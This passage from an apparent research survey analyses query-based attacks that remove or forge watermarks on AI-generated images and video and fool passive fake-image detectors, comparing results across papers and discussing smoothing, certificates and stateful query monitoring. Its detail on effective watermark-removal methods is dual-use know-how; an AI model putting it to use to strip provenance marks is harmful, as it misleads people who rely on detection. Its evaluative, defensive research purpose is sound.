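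The two attacks use different information and different measures of success, yet both fooled DE-FAKE more easily than the watermark detectors, so the ranking probably does not depend on either method alone. Even so, the watermarked images were close to the detectors' decision boundaries. In the attacks by Guo and colleagues that used full knowledge of the detectors, an ℓ∞ change of 0.01 was enough to remove every watermark.

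### Passive detectors with 500 queries

*FBA2D* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven decision-based attacks on nine passive detectors, with a much tighter limit of 500 queries. The detectors included convolutional networks such as CNNSpot and transformers such as ViT and Swin. An attack succeeded if it fooled the detector with a perturbation whose root mean squared error (RMSE), the ℓ2 norm divided by √d, was within a given limit. An RMSE of 0.05 is a typical change of about 13 of the 255 levels, and 0.01 is about 2.6 levels.

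The next table shows success rates on GenImage, a collection that pairs real photographs with generated images. The generated images in this test came from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Attack | CNNSpot, 0.05 | CNNSpot, 0.01 | ViT, 0.05 | ViT, 0.01 | Swin, 0.05 | Swin, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 41.0% | 6.3% | 27.5% | 7.1% | 83.9% | 26.4% |
| GeoDA | 47.9% | 18.7% | 48.8% | 23.9% | 78.4% | 34.3% |
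| Triangle Attack | 69.2% | 22.1% | 76.1% | 36.7% | 44.3% | 12.9% |
| FBA2D | 69.5% | 31.4% | 74.0% | 31.4% | 98.1% | 89.1% |

Triangle Attack, like SurFree, searches one random plane at a time. Each plane contains the original image and the current adversarial one, and the attack looks in it for a third point that still fools the detector and lies closer to the original. Chen, Li and colleagues' FBA2D adds a better starting image and a different choice of DCT patterns. It runs a white-box attack on a substitute detector and averages the images from several steps. If the average fools the target detector, FBA2D starts from it. Otherwise, it starts from an image of the opposite class.

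The starting image matters more here than on ordinary classifiers. With a random start, Triangle Attack succeeded on almost none of the images. Chen, Li and colleagues think this is because only a small region of image space counts as "generated", so random noise is unlikely to fall inside it. On a classifier with 1,000 labels, random noise only has to get any one of the wrong labels.

Changing a real image's label to "generated" was often harder than the reverse. When the attack could use only the lowest 10% of frequencies, it fooled CNNSpot within an RMSE of 0.05 on 99% of generated images but only 36% of real ones. Letting it also use the highest 10% of frequencies raised the rate for real images to 54%. But on ViT, at an RMSE of 0.01 and with only the lowest 10% of frequencies, the attack succeeded on 92% of real images and 53% of generated ones.

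This difference may also explain an odd pattern in the results on the other dataset, Synthetic LSUN. At an RMSE of 0.05, ADBA succeeded on 47% to 50% of images against each of the nine detectors. An attack would have about this success rate if it fooled a detector on nearly all images of one class and almost none of the other, and the test set contained equal numbers of each.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these data. First, a supplementary table lists average query counts between 501 and 728, above the stated limit of 500. Second, the results for the three newest detectors, PatchCraft, AIDE and Effort, follow those for Swin unusually closely. On GenImage, at an RMSE of 0.05, PatchCraft's figures are 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points below Swin's for all five rival attacks, even though those attacks' success rates on Swin range from 15% to 84%. Separate measurements on such different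 detectors would be unlikely to agree this closely, so the results for these three add little to those for Swin.

On the other six detectors, FBA2D succeeded on between 70% and 98% of GenImage images at an RMSE of 0.05. These results support the finding by Guo and colleagues that passive detectors fail at small perturbations, and FBA2D used far fewer queries. The results cover three perturbation sizes at a single query budget, so they do not form a query curve.

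*TIGA* (2026), a more recent paper on passive detectors, also uses a single query budget, allowing Square Attack and three other query-based attacks 1,000 queries each. It measures image quality with BRISQUE, which scores visible artefacts in the attacked image without comparing it with the original, so an image can score well despite a large perturbation.

### Removing the HiDDeN watermark

Queries can help an attacker more against watermarks than the results so far suggest. In those results, queries shrank the perturbation for passive detectors but did much less against watermarks. Jiang, Zhang and Gong published a counterexample a year before ImageDetectBench. They attacked HiDDeN, a watermark whose encoder and decoder are neural networks trained together. They tested 100 images from each of three collections, using 128 by 128 pixel images with 30-bit watermarks. An attacker had to make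 five or six of the 30 bits wrong.

Their attack, WEvade-B-Q, is HopSkipJump with two changes. It starts from a JPEG-compressed copy of the image where possible, and it stops once the perturbation has grown for several iterations in a row. The average ℓ∞ perturbation fell rapidly as the query budget increased. On images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, it was already down to 0.032 after 30 queries, which is about 8 of the 255 levels. Ordinary edits strong enough to remove nearly all the watermarks changed the images much more:

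| Change to the image | Average ℓ∞ perturbation |
|---|---|
| WEvade-B-Q, 30 queries | 0.032 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.109 |
| JPEG compression | 0.211 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.395 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.439 |

Thirty queries are fewer than the 100 probes that HopSkipJump's published settings use for the first estimate of the boundary's direction. If Jiang, Zhang and Gong kept those settings, the figure of 0.032 comes almost entirely from the compressed starting image and the binary search back towards the original. It therefore shows how close to the original the boundary lies along an easily found path, and is little evidence of how well HopSkipJump estimates directions.

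The table also exaggerates the attack's advantage over ordinary edits. Each edit used one strength for all the images, set high enough to remove the watermark from the most resistant ones, while WEvade-B-Q adjusted its perturbation to each image. Blurring can also have a large ℓ∞ norm just because it changes a few pixels along a sharp edge by a large amount. WEvade-B-Q still needed much smaller perturbations than the edits when Jiang, Zhang and Gong measured them by the ℓ2 norm or by SSIM, a score for structural similarity.

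Lowering the detection threshold raises the whole curve, because the attack must flip more bits. Jiang, Zhang and Gong also tried a two-sided detector, which flags images with suspiciously few matching bits as well as those with many. This change made almost no difference to the query attack, which stops near the first boundary it reaches and doesn't need to push the bit accuracy far below one half.

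Exposing HiDDeN's encoder and decoder to edited and attacked images during training increased the number of queries WEvade-B-Q needed to reach a perturbation of a given size. The attack could still reach a small perturbation with a moderate number of queries.

An attacker who could not query the detector did much worse. Jiang, Zhang and Gong trained a substitute encoder and decoder with the same algorithm as the target's and ran a white-box attack on the substitute. As they lowered the target's threshold, the share of images that evaded detection fell to zero, because the two decoders decoded different bits from the same image. Substitutes were more useful against the passive detectors in *FBA2D*, where the attack took its starting image from a substitute.

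### A longer watermark and a weaker version of the attack

Jiang, Zhang and Gong also tested UDH, a 256-bit watermark. UDH turns the bits into a picture resembling a QR code, converts this into a faint pattern and adds the pattern to the image. Plain HopSkipJump needed much larger perturbations than WEvade-B-Q on UDH, although the two attacks had reached perturbations of similar size on HiDDeN.

Both changes in WEvade-B-Q contributed to the difference. Plain HopSkipJump started from random noise, which could be very far from the watermarked image, and its perturbation sometimes grew again before the query budget ran out. Keeping the best image would have prevented this growth, so the growth is a weakness of the search, not protection by the watermark. The starting point limits the attack more seriously because a search that begins far away may use all its queries without getting close.

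For UDH, whether queries produce a small perturbation depends on the version of the attack. Testing with plain HopSkipJump alone would have made the watermark look much more secure than it was. That mistake cannot explain the high removal curve for smoothed StegaStamp, because Guo and colleagues also started from compressed images.

Jiang, Zhang and Gong also tested one older watermark, the 136-bit one that Stable Diffusion's public code added to its images. It uses fixed rules instead of trained networks. Fairly light JPEG compression lowered its bit accuracy to about one half, the level expected from unmarked images, so an attacker hardly needed queries. WEvade-B-Q removed the watermark with a smaller perturbation than compression did.

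Yes-or-no query attacks have since become one of several standard tests for new watermarks. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* includes such an attack and three others, in which the attacker has full access to the detector, only a stand-in for its output, or no feedback at all.

### The same watermark with and without smoothing

The HiDDeN and smoothed StegaStamp tests differ in watermark, image size and measure of perturbation, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. In *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test, comparing a base detector and a smoothed detector that used the same HiDDeN decoder. They trained the encoder and decoder with added Gaussian noise so that the decoder could still read noisy images. The smoothed detector used 100 noisy copies of each image, as in the StegaStamp test.

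The test used images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E, again at 128 by 128 pixels. With the same number of queries, the attack needed larger perturbations against the smoothed detector than against the base one, for both removal and forgery. Since the two detectors share a decoder, the difference must come from the smoothing.

Smoothing also made JPEG compression a less effective starting point for removal attacks. As Jiang, Guo and colleagues lowered the quality setting from 99 to 20, the share of watermarked images that the base detector missed rose to 25%, while the smoothed detector missed almost none. Removal attacks on the smoothed detector therefore had to start from even more heavily compressed images, which put them at a disadvantage before the search began.

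The experiment shows that smoothing increases the perturbation needed at a given number of queries, but more queries can still reduce it. Jiang, Guo and colleagues report larger perturbations for smoothed HiDDeN at equal query budgets, whereas Guo and colleagues found that removing the watermark from smoothed StegaStamp left visible damage. The second result is stronger, but it may depend on StegaStamp as much as on the smoothing. Even without smoothing, StegaStamp's detector missed almost no watermarks under the compression that removed a quarter of HiDDeN's, although the two groups trained their watermarks differently.

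### Removal from video

*VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to video. The watermarks included REVMark and VideoSeal, which were designed for video and each use 96 bits, and StegaStamp, applied to every frame. The decision-based test used Triangle Attack, which treated the whole video as one large image and started by adding Gaussian noise until the detector missed the watermark.

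In the removal test, the perturbation shrank fastest during the first 100 queries and slowly after that. Removing VideoSeal required much smaller perturbations than removing the other two watermarks, mainly because VideoSeal tolerates noise poorly, so the attack could start close to the original video. The ranking of the three watermarks in this test therefore reflects their resistance to noise at least as much as their resistance to query attacks.

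With access to the detector's score and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, Square Attack also removed VideoSeal's watermark far more often than the other watermarks. StegaStamp and REVMark failed only at larger limits. *VideoMarkBench* has no query-attack results for a fourth watermark, VideoShield, because VideoShield's detector takes nearly 11 seconds per video.

The slow progress after 100 queries is weak evidence that the boundary is far away. A video in the main removal test has 14 frames of 576 by 1,024 pixels, or about 24.8 million values, 165 times as many as a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. By the flat-boundary formula, an attacker who averaged 1,000 labels over all these dimensions would still have a perturbation nearly 200 times the minimum. Triangle Attack does not average labels, but it has the same number of possible directions to choose from, so its curve could look flat long before the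 perturbation got near the minimum.

A detector that decodes each frame separately also needs a rule for combining the results. One option is to flag the video if at least a set number of frames carry the watermark. To remove the watermark, an attacker must then change most of the frames, but a forger needs to change only a few. In the tests, this rule was the most resistant to removal and the least resistant to forgery.

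Some of the smaller differences depended on the attack. Videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, were the most vulnerable to Square Attack but less vulnerable than others to Triangle Attack. The query tests used only 40 videos for each combination of generator and style, so such differences may be weak evidence about the generators themselves.

### Forging a watermark

In ImageDetectBench, passive detectors and watermarks differ most clearly under forgery. HopSkipJump made DE-FAKE flag real images as AI-generated with little visible change, but attempts to use it to forge any of the three watermarks left obvious damage.

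Square Attack almost never succeeded even though it had access to the bit accuracy, which showed whether each change had gained a bit, so lack of feedback is not the whole reason for the failures.

The base HiDDeN detector is again the exception. Jiang, Guo and colleagues report that their query attack forged its watermark at the usual threshold of 0.83 but failed on the smoothed detector at the same threshold. Because the attack starts from an image that the detector already flags, "failed" presumably means that it could not bring this image close enough to the target.

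To obtain forgery curves for both detectors, Jiang, Guo and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.63, so that 19 matching bits out of 30 were enough. Of all 30-bit strings, 107,636,402 match a given watermark in at least 19 places, so if the bits of unmarked images are treated as coin flips, about 10% of those images would pass by chance. The smoothed detector still resisted forgery better at this threshold. But the perturbation sizes measured at 0.63 are of little use for estimating those needed against a detector with a low false positive rate, for which a forger needs about six more matching bits.

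Forgery also failed on video. Within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, Square Attack forged almost no watermarks in 1,000 queries. Jiang and colleagues started Triangle Attack from an unrelated watermarked video. With this attack, the average ℓ∞ perturbation stayed at 1, the largest possible value, for StegaStamp and VideoSeal. For REVMark, it fell with more queries, but only to 0.6.

The ℓ∞ norm is a coarse measure of progress in this test. It stays at 1 as long as a single value in the video differs from the original by its full range, even if the attack has restored all the others. A flat curve at 1 therefore shows that the attack did not produce a faithful copy of the target, but it may still have made some progress.

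The outcome also depended heavily on the starting video, as a second test that started from a watermarked version of the target video showed. Such a start is rarely realistic, because an attacker who could watermark the target video would not need to forge anything. But the test shows that forgery is difficult partly because the attacker has to find a watermarked starting point near the target. A removal attack can usually create a starting point by adding noise or compression.

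### Where the query curve falls

The table lists the results by detector and goal. Where a test used only one budget, it gives the success rate.

| Detector | Goal | Metric | Does the curve fall? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DE-FAKE (passive) | Removal and forgery | LPIPS | Yes, to low values | Guo and colleagues |
| Six passive detectors on GenImage | Both goals together | Success within RMSE 0.05 | No curve; 70–98% at a nominal 500 queries | Chen, Li and colleagues |
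| HiDDeN, 30 bits | Removal | ℓ∞ | Yes, rapidly; 0.032 after 30 queries | Jiang, Zhang and Gong |
| HiDDeN, trained on edited and attacked images | Removal | ℓ∞ | Yes, but it takes more queries | Jiang, Zhang and Gong |
| UDH, 256 bits | Removal | ℓ∞ | Depends on the attack; plain HopSkipJump does much worse and can rise | Jiang, Zhang and Gong |
| Smoothed HiDDeN | Removal | Perturbation size | Stays above the base detector's curve at equal budgets | Jiang, Guo and colleagues |
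| Smoothed HiDDeN | Forgery | Perturbation size | Attack fails at threshold 0.83; at 0.63, stays above the base detector's curve | Jiang, Guo and colleagues |
| StegaStamp and Stable Signature | Removal | LPIPS | Yes, but acceptable quality needs a high budget | Guo and colleagues |
| Smoothed StegaStamp | Removal | LPIPS | Stays high | Guo and colleagues |
| StegaStamp, smoothed StegaStamp and Stable Signature | Forgery | LPIPS | Stays high | Guo and colleagues |
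| REVMark, StegaStamp and VideoSeal on video | Removal | ℓ∞ | Yes, mostly in the first 100 queries | *VideoMarkBench* |
| StegaStamp and VideoSeal on video | Forgery | ℓ∞ | No, stays at 1 | *VideoMarkBench* |
| REVMark on video | Forgery | ℓ∞ | Yes, but only to 0.6 | *VideoMarkBench* |

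## Why the perturbation stays large for some watermark detectors

The perturbation can stay large as the number of queries grows either because no small perturbation fools the detector or because the search fails to find the small ones that do. In the first case, an attacker has to damage the image no matter how many queries are available, while in the second, the protection lasts only until someone writes a better search or obtains the decoder.

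### Full access shows that small perturbations exist

A white-box attack can distinguish these cases. Guo and colleagues ran one on their Stable Diffusion images and the matching ordinary images. Within a fixed ℓ∞ limit, the attack moved the decoded bits away from the true watermark for removal, or towards it for forgery. Smoothed StegaStamp needed a separate attack. The version that Jiang, Guo and colleagues describe adds 100 noise vectors to the image at each step, finds the noisy copy with the median bit accuracy and takes the gradient from that copy.

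For every detector in the test, a perturbation limit of 0.01 was enough to remove the watermark from every image, and 0.005 was enough to forge it on every image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, these limits allow changes of at most 2.6 and 1.3 of the 255 levels. On the −1 to 1 scale that some watermark programs use, the changes would be half as large. Either way, small perturbations are enough, so when the perturbation stays large in a query attack on StegaStamp, smoothed StegaStamp or Stable Signature, the search has failed to find a smaller one that works.

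Distance still explains part of the gap between watermark detectors and passive ones. DE-FAKE, the strongest passive detector, failed on every image at a limit of 0.003 for both goals, so removal from the watermark detectors took a change up to about three times as large. On a flat boundary, a query attack's perturbation is proportional to the minimal one, so this difference carries over to the query curve. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels and 10,000 noise-free probes, the flat-boundary formula gives a perturbation about 11 times the minimum. The typical change is then about 9 levels if the minimum is 0.003 and about 28 levels, which is easy to see, if it is 0.01. These figures are rough because the white-box limits are upper bounds and HopSkipJump does not make all its queries in one batch.

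Forging a watermark took half the perturbation that removing one did when the attacker had full access to the detector, but forgery damaged the image more than removal when the attacker could only send queries. Since the boundary is closer for forgery, distance cannot explain the greater damage, and something about the search must make forgery harder.

### The number of bits to change

The next table gives the number of bits an attacker has to change for each watermark, assuming that a marked image starts with every bit correct and an unmarked image with half of them correct.

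| Watermark | Bits | Matches needed | Bits to spoil for removal | Bits to correct for forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 30 | 25 or 26 | 5 or 6 | 10 or 11 |
| StegaStamp | 32 | 27 | 6 | 11 |
| Stable Signature | 48 | 38 | 11 | 14 |
| UDH | 256 | about 157 | about 100 | about 30 |

For the short watermarks, forgery requires more changes than removal, and the changes must be specific. Any damage that scrambles the decoder's output leaves about half the bits correct, which is enough to remove a watermark but almost never enough to forge one.

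In the white-box results, forging StegaStamp takes a smaller perturbation than removing it, even though forging requires flipping more bits, so the number of bits does not determine the distance to the boundary. It can still make the boundary harder to search. In a simple model, each bit flips when the image crosses its own flat surface, and all these surfaces meet at right angles. The nearest successful forgery then lies at a corner where 11 surfaces meet. A small random probe from that corner keeps the "watermarked" answer only if it lands on the correct side of all 11, which happens once in 2¹¹ = 2,048 tries. A few hundred probes would usually all return the same answer and give no information about direction. At the corresponding corner for removal, one probe in 2⁶ = 64 succeeds.

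Extending the earlier calculation to such a corner, where k surfaces meet, shows that an attacker needs (2ᵏ − 1)/k times as many probes as on a flat boundary, or about 10 times as many for removal and 186 times as many for forgery. In practice, the search would slow down before it reached the corner and leave a larger perturbation. A white-box attacker avoids this problem because they can see a separate score for every bit and work on all 11 bits together.

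This fits the forgery results for smoothed HiDDeN, where the query attack made progress only after Jiang, Guo and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.63, which left about four bits to correct. It may also explain why Square Attack failed at forgery even though it had access to the bit accuracy. Bit accuracy changes only when a whole bit flips, so most of the squares that the attack tries provide no useful information.

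The model overestimates how hard a watermark is to remove when bits flip together. It implies that local probing has almost no chance of removing the 256-bit UDH watermark, yet Jiang, Zhang and Gong's modified attack produced images much closer to the original than plain HopSkipJump did. Their attack started from a compressed image, and the compression had already flipped many bits at once.

The number of wrong bits needed for removal cannot explain why some detectors resist it better than others. HiDDeN and StegaStamp both require about six wrong bits, but the attack removed HiDDeN's watermark with a small perturbation after 30 queries. The number does matter within a single detector, since HiDDeN's curve rose at lower thresholds.

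### Training against common edits

Guo and colleagues trained StegaStamp's encoder and decoder for 3,000 iterations. In the last 2,000, they edited each watermarked image before decoding it, choosing at random from JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, blur, brightness and contrast. The encoder learned to embed a pattern that survives such edits. This should push the decision boundary away from a watermarked image in most directions, but it may not move the boundary far in the direction where it is closest to the image.

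StegaStamp still detected all 100 watermarked images under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, although the white-box attack removed every watermark with changes of at most 0.01. The noise was about twenty times as large. Both results are consistent with a flat boundary, which random noise can cross only if it is hundreds of times larger than the minimal perturbation. The protection also extended to edits that the training did not include. Under HEIF compression, another kind of noise and an elastic distortion, the watermark detectors classified about 95% of images correctly as long as the LPIPS score stayed at or below 0.20, compared with about 85% for the passive detectors.

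The training edited only watermarked images, so it should protect against removal more than against forgery. It did not push the bits decoded from an unmarked image away from the thresholds where they flip, which may be why forgery took the smaller white-box perturbation.

But training on edits is not enough by itself. Guo and colleagues trained the passive detectors on the same five edits, and HopSkipJump still fooled DE-FAKE with little visible change. A passive detector depends on whatever traces the generator left, whereas a watermark encoder can strengthen its own signal. HiDDeN also remained vulnerable after training on edited and attacked images. The white-box attack by Jiang, Zhang and Gong needed larger changes than before, but they were still small, as were those from their query attack. The training had also moved the nearest part of the boundary, but only a short distance.

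### Longer watermarks

Plain HopSkipJump matched Jiang, Zhang and Gong's modified attack on 30-bit HiDDeN but did much worse on 256-bit UDH. They suggest this is because a short watermark gives the detector a much simpler decision boundary. In the corner model, more bits mean more surfaces and more ways for a set of flipped bits to cross the threshold.

Watermark length does not predict which watermarks resist query attacks. The most resistant detector, smoothed StegaStamp, uses 32 bits, about the same number as HiDDeN. Stable Signature uses 48 bits and did no better than StegaStamp. UDH differs from HiDDeN in embedding method as well as length, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of length.

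Longer watermarks could also make forgery easier relative to removal, because they can use a lower threshold. By the counts above, a forger has to correct about a third of the bits for StegaStamp but only about a ninth for UDH, while the share of bits that removal must corrupt rises from 19% for StegaStamp to 39% for UDH.

### Random answers near the boundary

StegaStamp and its smoothed version share an encoder and a decoder. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the two had similar error rates at every white-box limit, but only the smoothed version's removal curve stayed high. Smoothing must therefore have made the search harder without moving the boundary much.

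One possible reason the perturbation stays large is that the detector's answers are random. In both papers on smoothed watermarks, the detector draws its noise during detection. If every query gets fresh noise, the same image can be flagged on one query and passed on the next. A detector that reused the same noise vectors would always give the same answer for the same image, so this explanation would not apply to it.

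Suppose a detector randomly gives the wrong label for a share p of the probes, regardless of where they land. When the attacker averages the probes, the wrong labels cancel some of the right ones, so the useful part of the average is multiplied by 1 − 2p while the noise stays the same. The attacker then needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many probes to reach the same accuracy, which is 1.6 times as many at p = 0.1, 25 times at p = 0.4 and 100 times at p = 0.45.

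A smoothed detector's wrong labels are concentrated near the decision boundary, where about half the noisy copies fall on each side and either label is about equally likely. Far from the boundary, nearly all the copies agree, so the label is reliable. With 100 copies and noise of standard deviation σ, the unreliable zone extends at least about σ/8 to either side of the boundary, which is 0.0125 in ℓ2 for σ = 0.1.

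HopSkipJump's published probes are far too short for such a zone. For a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels at a distance of 10 from the original, each probe is about 0.0002 long and moves only about a millionth of a unit across the boundary, so the labels are almost random. Under the flat model, averaging them to the usual accuracy would take more than 100 million times as many probes as with noise-free answers. Probes half as long as the distance to the original would typically move 0.023 across the boundary, and the attacker would need only about 30% more of them than with noise-free answers, assuming the boundary is still roughly flat over such a long step.

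### An attack built for random answers

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, adapted HopSkipJump to classifiers that answer at random. They first measured how badly the original attack copes. On MNIST digits, they changed a fixed share of the labels at random and recorded the median ℓ2 distance, divided by √d:

| Labels changed | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of 3 queries | PopSkipJump |
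|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

One wrong label in 20 almost quadrupled HopSkipJump's perturbation. The binary search is more fragile than the averaging. It takes about 15 steps on a digit image, so at this error rate more than half of all searches contain a wrong label, and a single wrong label can send the search to a point far from the boundary. By the formula above, averaging needs only 23% more probes at p = 0.05.

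PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a statistical one. It keeps a running estimate of where the boundary lies, how gradually the answers change around it and how noisy they are elsewhere, and it places each query where the answer should be most informative. It uses these estimates to calculate how many probes it needs to find a direction as accurate as HopSkipJump would get from a noiseless classifier. Its probes are also much longer, which seems essential against a smoothed detector, based on the calculation above.

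Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested PopSkipJump on 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four sources of randomness, including Gaussian noise on the input and random cropping. After the same number of iterations, its perturbations were about as small as those HopSkipJump found on the classifier without noise. However, it needed more queries, up to a million per image at high noise levels. They concluded that defences based on such randomness add almost no robustness against decision-based attacks. Their distance measure favours the attack, though, because it uses full access to the classifier to find the true boundary along the direction the attack chose. A real attacker might be left with an image slightly on the wrong side of that boundary.

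Noise looks more useful when the number of queries is fixed. In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) allowed PopSkipJump 20,000 queries and an ℓ2 perturbation of 3 on CIFAR-10. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 raised the share of images that withstood the attack by almost 13 percentage points, to 60%, but lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 95% to 65%. Noise of 0.05 did better on both measures, with 71% of images withstanding the attack and an accuracy of 82%. The two papers are compatible if noise means an attacker needs more queries to find a small perturbation but doesn't make that perturbation any larger.

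Neither paper tested a watermark detector, and both added noise to a single copy of each image. A median over 100 copies is less random, so PopSkipJump should work better against it. Image size could be a bigger obstacle. On ImageNet, Zimmer and colleagues allowed PopSkipJump 40,000 queries and a perturbation of 21, and it succeeded on only 3% of images with no defence. SurFree succeeded on 39%. If PopSkipJump failed against smoothed StegaStamp at a similar budget, that would be weak evidence that the smoothing was responsible.

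Random answers also affect how to interpret the existing tests. HopSkipJump can no longer guarantee that its current image fools the detector, because a smoothed detector may flag an image it passed earlier. Noisy answers can also make the perturbation grow for several iterations, which would make the attack by Jiang, Zhang and Gong stop early, with much of its query budget unused.

Smoothing can also move the decision boundary. Jiang, Guo and colleagues found that, above a certain perturbation size, white-box attacks on HiDDeN succeeded less often against the smoothed detector than against the base one, even when the attacks accounted for the smoothing. A more distant boundary may therefore partly explain the larger perturbations in their query tests on smoothed HiDDeN. The StegaStamp results show little sign of this.

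### What the smoothing certificate guarantees

Smoothed watermarks also come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below some radius R can change the detector's answer. The method comes from image classification, where Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight ℓ2 guarantee for Gaussian noise.

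The argument compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the perturbed image. The clouds have the same shape, and their centres are less than R apart. If R is small compared with σ, they overlap so much that the decoder cannot behave very differently on them. More exactly, suppose a share q of the copies around the original have a bit accuracy of y or less. Around the perturbed image, that share is at most

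Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + R/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The median can fall to y only if this share reaches one half, which requires q to be at least Φ(−R/σ). The certified lower bound on the bit accuracy is therefore the largest y for which

Pr(bit accuracy of a noisy copy ≤ y) ≤ Φ(−R/σ).

If the bound is at or above the detection threshold, no removal attack with a perturbation of size R or less can succeed. For R = σ, Φ(−1) is about 0.16, so the watermark is safe from these attacks if at most 16% of the noisy copies fall below the threshold. For R = 2σ, the limit is 2.3%. A similar upper bound, which uses Φ(R/σ), applies to forgery attacks.

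The formula does not include the number of queries. The guarantee covers every image within R of the original, so a better search cannot defeat it, even with a million queries or full access to the decoder.

The certified radius is small, however. Jiang, Guo and colleagues used σ = 0.1, 10,000 noisy copies per certificate and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if every copy decodes perfectly, a sample of that size can only show that the failure rate is below about 0.07%, which gives a certified radius R of 3.2σ, or 0.32. A million copies would raise the maximum radius only to about 0.44.

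An ℓ∞ change of 0.01 to every value of a 128 by 128 colour image has an ℓ2 norm of 0.01 × √49,152, or about 2.2. The largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify is 3.2σ, or 0.32 for σ = 0.1, so the change is about seven times that radius. This assumes pixel values from 0 to 1. If σ = 0.1 refers to HiDDeN's scale of −1 to 1, the ratio is about fourteen. On the 0-to-1 scale, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.32 spread over the whole image changes a typical value by less than half a pixel level, not much more than the error from rounding to whole levels. The gap widens on larger images because the ℓ2 norm of a 0.01 change grows with the number of pixels, while the limit of 3.2σ does not.

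More noise would increase the certified radius as long as the decoder could still read the noisy copies. Jiang, Guo and colleagues found that certified robustness fell when the noise level σ was too small or too large. Training the decoder on noisy images improved certified robustness.

The certificate rules out only perturbations much smaller than the 0.01 at which white-box attacks remove the watermark. It is therefore consistent with those attacks, and it cannot explain why the perturbation stays visible in some query attacks.

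An ideal detector would take the median over all possible noise, but a real one has to estimate that median from a sample, as Cohen and colleagues also note for classifiers. If 40% of the noisy copies of a perturbed image fall below the threshold, the true median is still above it, but a detector that samples 100 copies would miss the watermark on about 2% of queries. An attacker who kept resubmitting the image would eventually get a miss, although the detector might still find the watermark when someone else checked the image.

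*Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tests smoothing as a practical defence of classifiers against black-box attacks. It reports a major mismatch between the settings that give a high certified radius and those that defeat such attacks while preserving accuracy. A high certified radius is therefore a poor guide to how well a smoothed detector will resist query attacks.

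### The starting image and the choice of metric

If a watermark survives compression well, a removal attack has to start from a badly damaged copy, and a search with a limited number of queries may never get from there to a small perturbation. This probably contributes to StegaStamp's high curves. It is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the plain and smoothed versions, because Guo and colleagues found smoothed StegaStamp only slightly more resistant to ordinary edits.

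A forgery attack starts from a different image than the target, and traces of that starting image can remain in the result. But Guo and colleagues describe the same kind of start for all their forgery attacks, and against DE-FAKE the search still ended close to the target image. So the starting image can make forgery harder, but it may not be the only reason forgery fails on watermarks.

Measuring with LPIPS adds some uncertainty, because the perturbation could be shrinking in ℓ2 while the LPIPS curve stays level. But the published forgeries show obvious damage, and Jiang, Guo and colleagues also found larger perturbations on smoothed HiDDeN when they measured perturbation size directly, so LPIPS did not create the effect.

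### Experiments that would separate the remaining explanations

The white-box results show that small perturbations exist, and comparisons between watermarks show that neither length nor the number of bits is the main reason some resist removal better than others. For removal from smoothed StegaStamp, it is still unclear how much of the perturbation is due to random answers and how much to the starting image. A researcher could run HopSkipJump against the detector with fresh noise for every query, and again with the same 100 noise vectors throughout. Fixing the noise makes the answers repeatable and should leave the boundary in roughly the same place. If the perturbation curve then fell to the level of plain StegaStamp, random answers would be the cause. Starting the attacks on both versions from one image that fools them both would measure the effect of the starting image.

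Under the corner model, the search in a forgery attack should get much harder as the number of bits to correct grows. A researcher could test this by varying the threshold of a single decoder and running both the query attack and a white-box attack at each setting. The test should compare the two perturbations as a ratio, because a lower threshold also brings the boundary closer. If the model is right, the ratio of the query attack's perturbation to the white-box attack's should rise sharply with the threshold.

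Measuring the effect of watermark length requires watermarks of, say, 32, 64, 128 and 256 bits from one architecture, trained on the same edits and matched for image quality. Plotting every curve in both ℓ2 and LPIPS, with the white-box perturbation marked as a reference level, would show how much of the remaining perturbation comes from the black-box search.

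## Experiments with limits, monitoring and other defences against queries

A service can make query attacks harder without changing its classifier, either by limiting how many queries each user may make or by watching the queries for signs of an attack. With a limit of 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median perturbation on ImageNet would have been more than eleven times as large as it was with 20,000. But newer attacks need fewer queries. ADBA typically needs fewer than 300, and a limit low enough to stop it would also restrict many honest users. Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts.

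### How a stateful defence works

Most query attacks submit many images that differ only slightly from one another, and a stateful defence looks for that pattern. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design, in which a feature extractor turns each query into a short fingerprint and the defence compares it with stored fingerprints of earlier queries. If its similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold, the defence acts, for instance by refusing the query or banning the account.

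Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first defence of this kind against adversarial examples. They trained a small network to turn each image into 256 numbers that stay similar when the image is rotated, shifted or brightened. For each new query, the defence finds the 50 most similar queries from the same user and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the defence bans the account and clears that user's history. Chen et al. set the threshold so that 0.1% of the images in a random stream of training images would set off an alarm.

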